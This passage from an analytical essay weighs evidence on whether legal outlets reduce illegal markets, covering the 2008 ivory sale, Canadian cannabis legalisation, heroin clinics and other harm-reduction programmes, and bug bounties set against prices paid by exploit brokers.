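Prices are a harder problem for them. Do and colleagues find no marked change in the price of raw ivory in 2008, either in China or in sub-Saharan Africa. The Chinese price is weak evidence because a legal outlet can push black-market prices up or down. The African price is more informative because it is closer to what poachers receive. Do and colleagues later estimated that poaching responds weakly to price. If that also holds for large price changes, poachers would have needed about three and a half times the old price to kill 66 percent more elephants.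 Ivory price records are rough, but a change that large should be visible in them. Poaching could have increased without a price rise if it had become cheaper or safer that year, but more lenient conditions in Chinese shops wouldn't obviously have that effect.

The critics' alternative explanation is that rangers changed how they classified carcasses. Do and colleagues show that relabelling seven illegal carcasses as legal, out of nearly 1,000 found in 2008, makes the jump statistically insignificant, but only if all seven were at the smallest sites, in the same year, and misclassified in the same direction. A European grant for ranger training could explain such a bias, because better-trained rangers may have identified illegal killings that they would once have recorded as "unknown", which PIKE treats as not illegal. However, CITES reports that unknown deaths declined gradually, which would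 not produce a sudden jump.

Some of the advisory group's other objections are weaker. It suggests that cheaper shipping in 2008 made smuggling more profitable, but Hsiang and Sekar say that, according to the study it cites, shipping costs were unusually high in 2008 and fell in 2009. It also mentions a nine-year moratorium on further sales, but CITES had already announced this in 2007. The group is right that several causes could have acted together, and Hsiang and Sekar say they never claimed the sale was the only cause.

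On this evidence, the claim that the sale caused a 66 percent jump is plausible but unproven, and the lack of any marked change in African prices in 2008 is strong evidence against a jump of that size. There is even less support for the hope that the sale would reduce poaching. Neither side finds a lasting fall after 2008, although a rising trend could hide a small reduction.

The increase was not permanent, although Hsiang and Sekar described it that way in 2019. PIKE in Africa peaked in 2011 and fell to 0.43 in 2019 and 0.39 in 2023. The decline is weak evidence about the sale's effect, since much else could have changed poaching in the meantime. Campaigners still treat the question as settled. Humane World for Animals states that the 2008 sales led to "a massive spike in elephant poaching across Africa".

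### Legal cannabis in Canada

Canada legalised cannabis on 17 October 2018, with controls on how companies produce and sell it. To evaluate the law, Health Canada piloted a survey of users in 2017 and has run it every year since, according to its *Canadian Cannabis Survey 2024* (2024). The survey provides a baseline, but its answers are weaker evidence than elephant carcasses because they depend on what people are willing to admit.

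In the 2024 survey, 72 percent said they bought from legal shops or websites, up from 37 percent in 2019 (Marijuana Moment, 2024). The share naming an illegal source fell from 16 percent to 3 percent (International CBC, 2024). Many of the others grew their own cannabis or got it from friends and family, who could have bought it legally or illegally.

Other surveys find more illegal buying. *Seven years later*, by the Canadian polling firm Pollara, reports that 84 percent of the past year's users buy legally, 66 percent buy only legally, and 13 percent still buy illegally. Strategy's *More buyers turning to legal cannabis sources* describes a Statistics Canada survey, taken about five years after legalisation, in which 71.7 percent had bought only from legal sources. The 3 and 13 percent figures probably differ because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who usually buys from a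 shop but occasionally from a dealer would count as an illegal buyer only if the pollster asked about every source.

The legal share can be high even if the illegal market hasn't shrunk, because the number of users may have grown. Reported use has grown. Pollara finds that 27 percent of Canadians used cannabis in the past year, about double the roughly 13 percent who reported using it before legalisation. If the number of users has really doubled, the illegal share has to fall below about half before there are fewer illegal buyers than at the start.

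The share of Canadians who buy cannabis illegally seems to have fallen well below its level before legalisation. If 27 percent of Canadians use cannabis and 13 percent of those users buy it illegally, then about 3.5 in every 100 Canadians are illegal buyers. Before legalisation the figure was somewhat below 13 in 100, because some users grew their own, were given it or had medical access. If the survey answers are roughly right, the shift to legal sellers has reduced the number of illegal buyers by more than the growth in use has increased it.

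Pollara accepts that users may under-report illegal purchases but thinks the degree of under-reporting is likely to be stable. That is doubtful, since a person with a legal shop nearby may be more embarrassed to mention a dealer. But for under-reporting to explain the whole fall from 13 to 3.5, nearly three-quarters of today's illegal buyers would have to be concealing their purchases. The volume of illegal sales is less certain than the number of buyers, because the people who stayed with dealers may be heavy users.

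The doubling in use is less certain than the shift in purchases. Before October 2018, reporting use meant admitting to a crime, so the earlier figure is probably too low. Health Canada's *Canadian Substance Use Survey*, a newer survey with data from 2025, warns that some changes may reflect better data capture rather than changes in behaviour. Use might also have risen without legalisation, and because the whole country legalised on the same day, no province can serve as a comparison group. The lack of a comparison group matters less for purchases, because there were no legal recreational shops before legalisation.

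### Teenagers and poisonings

Cannabis from a licensed shop can leak to people below the legal age, for example through an older friend, and their use still counts as illicit misuse. Illegal purchases among adults could therefore fall while illicit use among teenagers rises. Marijuana Moment reported that youth use was steady in the 2024 survey, which is mildly reassuring, but the survey starts at age 16 and has no comparison group.

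The United States offers a better test than Canada because states legalised cannabis at different times. Researchers can ask school students the same questions in every state, then compare changes in states that legalised with changes in states that hadn't yet done so. They would need to check that teenage use was following similar trends in both groups beforehand, since states with high teenage use may have been quicker to legalise. Cannabis carried across state borders would also weaken the comparison, because it could affect use in states that hadn't legalised. The Canadian figures alone can't establish the effect on teenagers.

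Poisonings need to be considered separately because they measure harm rather than illegal trade. Hospitals treat a sick child wherever the cannabis came from, so their records avoid some of the problems of surveying users. But once the drug is legal, doctors may recognise more cases and parents may be more open with them.

Brown reports in *Only about 5% of cannabis purchases in Canada come from irregular sources* that the proportion of users who smoke cannabis has fallen by 20 percentage points since legalisation, and Pollara finds that slightly more users now eat it than use the dried flower. A small child is much more likely to swallow a cannabis sweet than to smoke, so this shift may have increased poisonings. If it did, the law could have reduced illegal sales while increasing one kind of harm. A decision-maker would want figures for illegal sales and for poisonings by age and product.

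### Why the two outlets may have worked differently

Canada's legal cannabis shops seem to have taken most of the illegal market's customers, while the 2008 ivory sale did not visibly reduce poaching. The two outlets differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

| Difference | Ivory, 2008 | Cannabis in Canada | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | A fixed stock, which two governments released gradually | Continuous production, with about 3,000 shops | The supply model predicts an effect, but neither case isolates it |
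| Price | China set a high retail price, which became known in 2009 | Users' typical monthly spending fell from $73 in 2018 to $63 in 2024 | Conjecture |
| Telling legal from illegal | Dealers reused official photo cards for smuggled carvings | Buyers can go to a licensed shop | There are reports of reused cards, but their effect on poaching is unknown |
| Enforcement | Critics doubted China's controls, while CITES inspectors approved them | Unlicensed sale remains illegal | Conjecture |

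The high price of legal ivory in China can't explain a jump in poaching in 2008 if it became known only in 2009, though some commentators blamed it for the rise. It may have limited how many buyers switched to legal ivory later. The effect of price is also unclear from the Canadian spending figures. People may spend less because cannabis is cheaper, because they use less of it, or because the mix of users has changed.

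Continuous supply is probably the most important difference. A shop that restocks every week can keep its customers, whereas a limited stockpile can attract buyers and then run out. Ivory also lasts, so a legal sale can go on legitimising ivory and helping illegal ivory pass as legal for decades. Hsiang and Sekar expect one-time legal sales of drugs to have less persistent effects because drugs are soon used up, which is a sensible argument, though they didn't test it.

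Canadian users gave their reasons for buying legally in the Statistics Canada survey: 38 percent named product safety, 16.9 percent convenience and 12.9 percent a wish to obey the law. This suggests that the shops won customers mostly by offering a better product, which a dealer would struggle to match. But people don't always know why they changed their habits, and the survey doesn't show how many would go back to a dealer if legal prices rose.

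The data in the two cases also cover different parts of a market. Elephant carcass data show illegal production wherever the ivory ends up, while Canadian surveys show what residents buy. The surveys would therefore miss an illegal grower who lost local customers and began selling abroad.

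## Restricting supply to people already involved: evidence from drug policy

Unlike Canada's cannabis shops, which sell to any adult, Swiss heroin clinics exclude nearly everyone. The clinics are a form of harm reduction, which aims to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. Brookings (2024) traces its modern history to the 1980s, when programmes that supply clean syringes opened across Europe and later in the United States, partly because HIV was spreading. Harm reduction now also includes supervised sites, where people take drugs they bought elsewhere, and the distribution of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses.

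These outlets mostly serve people who already use drugs, which limits the growth effect. A clinic could still create new users indirectly if its drugs reach people who aren't patients, if it makes drug use seem more acceptable, or if it lowers the street price of heroin. Nordt and Stohler (2009), in *Low-threshold methadone treatment, heroin price, police activity and incidence of heroin use*, describe the price effect as a common concern about methadone treatment.

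### Heroin treatment

Most patients in the original Swiss heroin trials had no randomly assigned comparison group. This is a serious weakness, because people tend to seek treatment when their lives are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway. Later trials in Britain and Canada randomly assigned patients to heroin or methadone.

The British trial, RIOTT, recruited people who were receiving oral methadone but still regularly injecting street heroin. *Methodology for the Randomised Injecting Opioid Treatment Trial (RIOTT)* (Lintzeris, Strang and colleagues, 2006) describes three groups, one given injectable heroin, one injectable methadone and one improved oral methadone treatment. After six months, about two-thirds of the heroin group were giving urine samples free of street heroin at least half the time, compared with about a fifth of the oral methadone group. *‘This is hardcore’*,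 a later study of a heroin clinic in Middlesbrough, notes that more of the heroin patients also stayed in treatment.

Everyone in RIOTT had already done badly on oral methadone, so the trial compared heroin with a treatment that had failed them. This comparison is right for a clinic with the same entry rule, but it probably overstates the benefit for heroin users in general.

Canada's NAOMI trial had stricter criteria. According to *Client satisfaction among participants in a randomized trial*, participants had to be at least 25, inject opioids daily, and have at least five years of dependence and two previous treatments. Street heroin use fell drastically among those who were prescribed heroin. Patients might have exaggerated this improvement, and a urine test can't easily distinguish prescribed heroin from street heroin. The researchers therefore gave a small group hydromorphone, another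 opioid, without telling them which drug they were getting. Any heroin in this group's urine had to come from the street, so the researchers could use urine tests to check what these patients said.

These trials are strong evidence of diversion among the people a clinic admits, but they could not detect recruitment because they followed only people who already used heroin.

### New heroin users in Zurich

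The most direct evidence on recruitment comes from a 2006 study by Carlos Nordt and Rudolf Stohler, who used treatment records to work out when patients first used heroin regularly. Swissinfo's *Heroin loses its attraction* reports that they had these dates for 7,256 people, 76 percent of those who received substitution treatment in the canton of Zurich between 1991 and March 2005. The annual number of new users fell by three quarters within a decade. Drug Policy Facts' *Decline in Incidence of Heroin Use* quotes their finding that the trend was the same in urban and rural areas.

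The national pattern was similar. The University of Zurich estimates that about 3,675 people in Switzerland began using heroin regularly in the peak year, around 1990, and about 1,000 a year from 2001. Even if every new user after 2001 had started because of the clinics, which is very unlikely, the growth effect would have been about 1,000 people a year, just over a quarter of the peak before the clinics opened.

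The decline is much weaker evidence that the clinics discouraged heroin use. New use peaked in every canton in the early 1990s, before heroin prescription began in 1994. The Zurich records also come mainly from methadone treatment, a much larger programme than heroin prescription.

Nordt and Stohler discuss two other explanations, reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Heroin-Assisted Treatment and Decline in Problematic Heroin Use*. Heroin may spread through groups of friends until few of the remaining non-users are willing to try it, or younger people may avoid the drug after seeing what it did to the previous generation. Nordt also told Swiss radio that people had come to see heroin use as an illness needing a doctor rather than as a crime. If so, medical supply may have made heroin less attractive, the opposite of what legitimation predicts, but the data can't separate this explanation from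 the others.

### Supervised consumption sites

Staff at supervised consumption sites watch people take their own drugs and intervene if someone overdoses. *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* (Garipy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at Canada's federally approved sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 without a reported death on site. Some of these people would have survived elsewhere, so the sites saved far fewer than 60,000 lives.

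Evaluators have also studied whether deaths fell nearby. After Insite opened in Vancouver in 2003, fatal overdoses fell by 35 percent within 500 metres and by 9 percent in the rest of the city. In Toronto, where nine sites opened in 2017 and 2018, the death rate within 500 metres of a site fell by 67 percent from May to July 2017 to the same months in 2019. Farther away it fell by 24 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

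The Toronto comparison covers only three months in each year and has no control group. A correction to the review *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* adds that the Toronto researchers analysed how deaths varied with distance from a site after the openings, adjusting for neighbourhood characteristics and local drug services. Death rates were lower nearer the sites, and this pattern was stronger in 2019 than in 2018. The corrected review still rates the study as having a high risk of bias.

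The Vancouver fall also seems too large for supervision alone to explain. According to Garipy and colleagues, only about 5 percent of injections in the neighbourhood around Insite were supervised in the early 2000s. If every injection carried the same risk, supervising 5 percent could prevent at most 5 percent of deaths. Unless Insite attracted people at unusually high risk, or taught them habits that they kept elsewhere, something besides the site must have contributed.

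Studies with control groups generally find that supervised consumption sites have no clear effect on deaths across larger areas. Panagiotoglou (2022), in *Evaluating the population-level effects of overdose prevention sites and supervised consumption sites*, matched parts of British Columbia that opened sites with similar parts that didn't. Reported overdoses, paramedic callouts and emergency visits declined, but the trend in deaths did not differ significantly. The analysis left out Insite's neighbourhood, where deaths were highest, because no other area was similar enough. A study of Ontario also found no overall relationship between deaths and the hours that sites were open, although deaths were lower in two health districts, London and Thunder Bay.

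These results are weak evidence about whether supervision works for the people who receive it, because Ontario's sites cover less than 1 percent of the province's risky drug use. Even perfect sites might reduce provincial deaths by only about 1 percent, far too little for such studies to detect.

Ontario has since banned sites within 200 metres of schools and childcare centres, and several closed in 2025. If the sites were preventing deaths nearby, deaths around the closed sites should rise relative to deaths around those that stayed open. But the province is funding treatment centres in their place, so this comparison would measure the combined effect of closing one service and opening another.

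### Crime near the sites

Residents often fear that a site will bring crime as well as drug users. *Overdose Prevention Centers, Crime, and Disorder in New York City* (Chalfin, del Pozo and Mitre-Becerril, 2023) compared the areas around two new sites with those around 17 syringe programmes that didn't supervise drug use. Over 13 months, relative to the comparison areas, reports of violent crime fell by 8 percent and reports of property crime rose by 2 percent. With only two sites, the margins of error are wide, and the change in property crime could be anywhere from a 17 percent fall to a 26 percent rise.

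Drug arrests near the New York sites fell by 83 percent, but the city had promised that clients could visit without police interference, so the fall probably reflects a change in policing rather than in drug use.

Aggravated assaults rose by 30 percent. Chalfin and colleagues call this increase statistically insignificant, but their standard error of about 11 percent implies that it is significant. *Toronto's Supervised Consumption Sites and Local Crime* (Panagiotoglou, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval of 10 to 54 percent for the same result. Simple assaults fell by about 20 percent, so the police may have classified more incidents as aggravated.

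Panagiotoglou and colleagues analysed police records from 2014 to mid-2025 for the areas within 400 metres of nine Toronto sites. Break-ins rose by 50 percent when the sites opened, then fell by about 1.2 percent a month relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the increase would take nearly three years to disappear. However, the study has no comparison areas, and the initial increase disappears when the analysis covers only the two years before and after each opening. Robberies and several kinds of theft declined over time. There is little evidence of a general crime wave, but break-ins may have been a real problem near some sites.

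### Does safety invite use?

Drug users who have clean syringes or naloxone might take more risks, as drivers of safer cars might. Economists call this moral hazard. People who already inject might do so more often, and people who were afraid to start might start. Syringe and naloxone programmes don't supply the drugs people misuse, so they are a fairly good test of whether making drug use safer is enough to increase it.

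*Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham 2022) provides the strongest evidence for moral hazard. Packham compared changes in 79 US counties where 86 exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with changes in counties without an exchange. In the preferred model, HIV diagnoses fell by about 1 per 100,000 people a year (15 percent), but opioid deaths rose by about 2.1 per 100,000 (22 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the rise in deaths is roughly 3 to 40 percent. Packham also tried 105 versions of the analysis. All showed a rise in deaths, and the rise was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 76.

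A syringe exchange could increase deaths by making injecting cheaper, or by introducing users to new suppliers and stronger drugs. Packham finds that arrests for opioid possession rose after exchanges opened, which fits both explanations. Either effect could occur even if no one thought injecting had become safer.

The main alternative explanation for Packham's result is fentanyl, a very strong opioid that began spreading through the United States in 2013. The result comes mostly from the 55 counties where exchanges opened between 2013 and 2016. Counties may have opened exchanges because injecting was becoming more dangerous, in which case deaths would have risen faster there anyway. Packham finds no sign of this before the openings, and no rise in deaths from alcohol or traffic accidents afterwards. But fentanyl could have reached a county at about the time its exchange opened, which these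 checks would not detect. In *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*, a review for the think tank R Street, McKenna also criticises the study's treatment of local drug conditions.

Packham's data also have gaps, because many opening dates were reconstructed from a 2017 directory, which could omit exchanges that had already closed. The finding is a serious warning about opening exchanges in places with fentanyl and little treatment, but it isn't settled.

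### The dispute over naloxone

In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), Doleac and Mukherjee studied US state laws, adopted at different times, that made naloxone easier to obtain. Using monthly data from urban areas, they found that opioid-related emergency visits rose by 15 percent and opioid-related theft by 30 percent, with no overall change in deaths. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14 percent. The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), also reports more emergency visits and theft and no measurable net fall in deaths.

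Even if the laws caused these increases, moral hazard may not be the reason. Doleac and Mukherjee point out that some people whom naloxone saves go on using drugs and stealing to pay for them. That would raise emergency visits and theft even if nobody took more risks, and their data can't separate the two effects. The difference matters for policy because extra drug use by people who would otherwise be dead doesn't mean that naloxone has failed.

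*With a Little Help from My Friends*, by Rees and colleagues, uses annual state data from 1999 to 2014 and finds instead that opioid deaths fell by 9 to 11 percent after states adopted naloxone laws. Doleac and Mukherjee prefer their own estimate because it uses monthly local data and includes 2015, which matters because most states passed their laws in 2014 or later. But those late dates also meant that they could follow many of the states for only a year or so. Neither team had good data on how much naloxone people received.

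Studies that follow individuals test moral hazard more directly. Researchers in Melbourne asked people who inject drugs about their habits before and after they received naloxone and training in its use. They found no increase in injecting, according to the National Drug Research Institute's *Does take-home naloxone training lead to riskier drug use?*. People may under-report their drug use, but this would hide an increase only if they under-reported more after training. *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, by Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues, reviewed the wider literature and found no evidence of greater use, according to AusDoc's *Review debunks take-home naloxone ‘myth’*.

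Teenagers are a better group for detecting recruitment into drug use, since few have already started. Bruzelius and colleagues found that US naloxone laws made no difference to the share of adolescents who had ever used heroin or injected drugs. HealthDay's *Naloxone access not linked to teen substance use* (2023) reports that where pharmacies dispensed more naloxone, the odds of heroin use were about 5 percent lower and the odds of injecting drugs about 7 percent higher. These small differences in opposite directions are poor evidence for any effect.

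Naloxone doesn't seem to lead people to start using drugs, and the evidence that it makes existing users more reckless is weak. It is less certain whether naloxone reduced total deaths while these laws were in effect.

### Leakage from British Columbia's safer supply

In March 2020, British Columbia began letting doctors and nurse practitioners prescribe opioids to people at high risk of overdose, so that they wouldn't have to rely on street drugs. Supporters call this "safer supply", and the province calls the drugs "prescribed alternatives". A patient could receive up to 14 hydromorphone tablets a day, and the prescriber decided whether anyone had to watch the patient take them.

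Slaunwhite, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Risk Mitigation Guidance for opioid and stimulant dispensations on mortality*, studied 5,882 people who received prescriptions for opioids, stimulants or both under the policy before September 2021. In the week after receiving at least one day's supply of opioids, people were 61 percent less likely to die of any cause and 55 percent less likely to die of an overdose than similar people who received none, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service. The reductions were about 90 percent for people who received four or more days' supply, according to a summary by Advancing Health (2024).

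The prescriptions may not explain all of the benefit. The First Nations Health Authority's *The Impact of Prescribed Opioid and Stimulant Safer Supply on Population Health* notes that recipients also saw doctors more, which could have protected them in other ways. People who collect a prescription on four days in a week may also be more stable than those who miss appointments, so the larger benefit seen with more days of prescriptions is weaker evidence for the programme than it appears.

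Results for the whole province are less encouraging. *British Columbia's Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2024) compared British Columbia with Manitoba and Saskatchewan and found that hospital admissions for opioid poisoning rose by 3.2 per 100,000 people per quarter after the policy began. *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2025) used data to the end of 2023 and six comparison provinces, weighted so that together they resembled British Columbia before the policy. It estimated a smaller rise in admissions of 1.7 per 100,000, or 33 percent.

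Neither study found a significant change in deaths, but deaths may still have changed. The confidence interval in the 2025 study runs from 3.0 fewer to 5.2 more deaths per 100,000 per quarter. The rate before the policy was about 4.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a two-thirds fall to more than a doubling.

### How both findings can be true

The studies measured different people and different outcomes. Only 7.6 percent of British Columbians with opioid use disorder received the prescriptions. If 100,000 people had the disorder and 2,000 of them would normally die of an overdose in a year, 152 of those deaths would be among the 7,600 recipients, assuming they faced an average risk. Cutting the recipients' deaths by 55 percent would save about 84 lives, or 4 percent of the total, a reduction that the provincial studies could not detect.

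If leaked tablets caused two extra hospital admissions for every thousand of the other 92,400 people, that would add about 185 admissions. The recipients would be safer and total deaths would be slightly lower, but hospitals would be busier. Hydromorphone is much weaker than fentanyl, so leaked tablets could plausibly cause many more admissions than deaths.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some recipients sold tablets to buy street drugs, and that leaked tablets may have attracted new users, including young people. However, they did not measure leakage in either of their studies, and the timing only partly fits this explanation. Admissions rose from 5.0 per 100,000 in late 2019 to 8.7 in the third quarter of 2020, then stayed around that level until the end of 2022. Prescriptions of the opioids covered by the policy rose another 52 percent between the second quarter of 2020 and early 2022.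 If leaked tablets were the main cause, admissions should probably have kept rising too.

The pandemic and a more toxic street supply could also explain the early jump. But the 2024 study finds a larger effect after the province expanded the programme in July 2021, and its estimate is larger without the first pandemic year. Leakage probably contributed to the rise in admissions, but nobody knows how much.

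### Witnessed doses and the end of decriminalisation

In March 2024, officials said there was no evidence of "widespread" diversion, according to 102.3 The Wave. The following February, leaked documents said that about 60 pharmacies were involved in diversion, according to *B.C. requires witness for those using supply drugs to stop diversion* (The Canadian Press, 2025). British Columbia immediately required new patients to take their doses in front of a health professional, and it extended the rule to all patients from 30 December (Government of British Columbia, 2025).

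The province had also decriminalised possession of up to 2.5 grams of certain drugs in January 2023. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that hospital admissions were 33 percent above the level before either policy under safer supply alone, and 58 percent above it once both policies were in force. People may have become less afraid to go to hospital, which would raise admissions without any increase in overdoses. Decriminalisation may also have made it easier to trade leaked tablets. The province made drug use in public places illegal again in 2024 and let the whole pilot end in January 2026.

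Witnessed dosing could have been a good test of the leakage explanation. If take-home tablets caused the extra admissions, admissions should fall relative to other provinces once patients can't carry tablets away. But the rule began applying to existing patients only a month before decriminalisation ended, so the two effects will be hard to separate. Evaluators would also need to follow people who left the programme because of the new rule, since some may have gone back to fentanyl.

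### Removing a supply that people already depend on

OxyContin, a prescription opioid, offers evidence on the opposite change, making a legal source harder to misuse. Many people crushed the pills to snort or inject them, and in 2010 the manufacturer introduced a version much harder to crush. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but many users switched to heroin. Heroin deaths rose fastest in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. This pattern is better evidence of switching than the national rise in heroin deaths, though heroin sellers may also have been expanding into those states for other reasons.

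Broader restrictions on prescribing seem to have had similar results. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* finds that supply controls reduced prescription opioid misuse and deaths from natural opioids such as morphine. But after some of these laws took effect, deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids rose. Fentanyl was spreading in the same years, so people switching from prescription opioids to illicit ones may explain only part of the increase.

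Doleac and Mukherjee note that many people became addicted to opioids that doctors had prescribed for pain and later moved to heroin. A loosely controlled supply can therefore create new users, who may move to something worse when it is cut off. This is a strong reason to set restrictions before opening an outlet, because adding them later affects people who have come to depend on it.

### Which restrictions matter?

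Screening has a clear rationale, but the heroin trials can't show how much it contributes, because they admitted only long-term users and so had no occasional users for comparison. The Zurich figures suggest that a screened programme can operate for years without causing a surge in new users. British Columbia also restricted prescriptions to people at risk, but some tablets still reached other people, so screening patients does little to protect others if patients can take the drug home.

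The case for use on site is stronger, though still indirect. Staff at the Swiss clinics catch patients trying to remove doses, but nothing similar stops patients who carry a day's supply of tablets. A shelter in Hamilton, Ontario, let residents use their prescribed opioids in a supervised room, and non-fatal overdoses fell from 0.93 to 0.17 per 100 nights of bed occupancy, according to *Innovations at the intersection of homelessness and substance use*. That result concerns safety rather than leakage, and there was no comparison group. Requiring use on site also deters patients who can't attend a clinic every day.

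Small doses are harder to defend, because a patient whose dose doesn't work has a reason to sell it and buy fentanyl. Participants in safer supply programmes told researchers that hydromorphone was an inadequate substitute for street opioids. The heroin clinics give each patient enough to replace what they were buying. Limiting how much of the drug patients can take away seems more useful than limiting how much they can use under supervision.

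The evidence for offering treatment alongside the outlet is mixed. Doleac and Mukherjee's 2018 paper finds worse effects on deaths in places with fewer treatment facilities, and Packham's estimated rise in deaths is larger in rural counties, where treatment is harder to reach. But such places differ in many other ways. An offer of treatment may also go unused. At an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1 percent of clients accepted a referral. RIOTT can't show whether offering treatment helps, since all its patients received treatment and only the drug and how they took it differed.

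## Paying for vulnerabilities: do bug bounties divert attackers?

A bug bounty has to compete with whatever else a hacker could do with a flaw, whereas a heroin clinic can attract users by supplying what they were already buying. Netscape, an early browser maker, coined the term "bug bounty program" in 1995 and set aside $50,000 for rewards, according to *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022). Hackers had been publishing flaws in its browser on a public mailing list, and Netscape paid only for flaws that stayed secret, so its bounty competed mainly with publicity rather than crime. Google and Facebook opened programmes in 2010 and 2011, and smaller firms mostly joined after platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd began to run bounties for many clients.

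### From report to repair

A typical bounty works as follows:

1. The firm publishes a scope, which lists the websites, apps or devices that outsiders may test, the methods they may use and the kinds of flaw that earn money.
2. It gives legal permission by promising not to pursue anyone who keeps to those rules.
3. A hacker finds a flaw and reports it privately, ideally with steps that reproduce it.
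4. Staff at the firm or the platform triage the report. They reject it, mark it as a duplicate of an earlier one, or accept it as new.
5. The firm pays the first person to report the flaw, and pays more for severe flaws.
6. The firm repairs the flaw and sends the repair to users.

The second step matters even to people who don't need the money. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top researchers, nearly a quarter had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble (Sridhar and Ng, 2021, *Hacking for good*).

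Users gain protection only at the sixth step. In Sridhar and Ng's data, the median time to resolve a report was 52 days, during which someone else could find and use the same flaw. The finder could also use it because, as Zrahia points out, a flaw is a non-rival good, meaning that several people can hold it at once. A hacker could sell a flaw to a criminal and then report it, and the firm would record only the report.

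Firms can run a public bounty, open to everyone, or a private one, limited to invited hackers. Public programmes on HackerOne engage about 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but receive roughly ten times as many invalid reports. Some programmes start private and later go public, as the Swiss swiyu programme did in 2026. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) examined 86 Bugcrowd programmes that made this switch. Activity rose sharply and then declined, but it remained higher than in similar programmes that stayed private.

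### What bounties and their rivals pay

An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, while criminals trade them on private forums. Few exploit prices are reliable. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks them by the quality of the evidence and treats brokers' price lists and forum listings as offers, not sales. The broker prices below come from TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* and Paganini's *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (2023). Two of the bounty ranges come from Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026) and Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

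| Buyer | What it pays for | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne clients, 2014 to 2020 | A typical valid report | About $370 | Payments (Sridhar and Ng) |
| HackerOne clients, 2021 | A typical critical flaw | About $3,000 | Payments (Wachs) |
| Google, open-source programme | A flaw in its open-source software | $100 to $31,337 | Offer (Poireault) |
| OpenAI, from November 2026 | An exceptional critical flaw | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Offer (Pogorelec) |
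| Buyers on a criminal forum | An exploit for Fortinet's firewall software | $30,000 | Asking price (*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*) |
| Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates | A full takeover through Chrome after one click | $2 million to $3 million | Offer (TrendAI) |
| Crowdfense | A full takeover of an iPhone with no click | $5 million to $7 million | Offer (TrendAI) |
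| Operation Zero, a Russian broker, 2023 | The best iPhone and Android exploits | Up to $20 million | Offer (Paganini) |

Comparing the top of this table with the bottom is misleading because the products are different. Crowdfense wants a chain of several flaws that reliably takes over a phone or browser. Most bounty reports describe flaws in one firm's website or app, and a broker like Crowdfense has little reason to buy those. To profit from such a flaw without a bounty, a hacker would usually have to steal something or find a criminal who will. A bounty of a few hundred dollars with no legal risk could look attractive by comparison, at least to someone without criminal contacts.

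The gap is still large when the products are similar. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) values a chain of three Chrome flaws, which the security firm XBOW assembled in six days, at $250,000. Crowdfense lists 8 to 12 times as much for a Chrome chain. Apple has gone furthest towards matching the brokers. In October 2025 it announced a top reward of $2 million for attacks as sophisticated as commercial spyware, with bonuses that could raise the total above $5 million.

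Brokers may also pay much less than they advertise. Peter Williams, an executive at a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, admitted in 2025 to selling a Russian broker at least eight components of his employer's exploits. The broker promised him up to $4 million, but he received about $1.3 million, or roughly $160,000 per component. These were parts rather than complete chains, so the payments are only loosely comparable with list prices. A seller in his position can't sue for the rest, so he has reason to discount a broker's offer. A bounty can therefore compete without matching the advertised price.

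Prices could also change quickly. d'Antoine's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) calls the future of the exploit market one of the most hotly debated topics in the field, as AI produces a glut of flaws. If a small team can build a Chrome exploit chain in six days, more sellers should eventually compete for the brokers' money.

### How much does the reward matter?

The price elasticity of supply is the percentage change in the quantity supplied when the price rises by 1 percent. Sridhar and Ng estimate that it is between 0.1 and 0.2 for bounty hunters, so a 10 percent increase in rewards would bring in only 1 to 2 percent more valid reports.

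The estimate comes from more than 3,800 observations of HackerOne programmes between August 2014 and January 2020. In one of the main models, the number of valid reports a programme receives each month rises by 0.79 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of its average bounty. Doubling the bounty therefore adds 0.79 × ln 2, or about 0.55 reports a month, which is about 14 percent of the four a typical programme receives.

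Sridhar and Ng infer that money isn't the main motive for most hunters, but think they have probably underestimated the elasticity because they couldn't measure how severe the flaws were. Severe flaws pay more and are harder to find, so the average bounty may be high in a given month because hunters found a few serious flaws, not because the firm offered more for the same flaw. They also use a statistical method to try to isolate changes in the number of new programmes from their causes, but don't do this for changes in rewards. If firms raise rewards when they receive fewer reports, higher rewards will look less effective than they are.

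This elasticity, even if estimated perfectly, would not show how attackers respond, because it describes people who already report flaws for rewards of a few hundred dollars. Someone holding an exploit worth $2 million might react very differently to an offer of $1 million. HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers care least about the size of the reward, while the best hackers, who have other opportunities, care more. That suggests raising all rewards is a wasteful way to attract the people most able to do damage.

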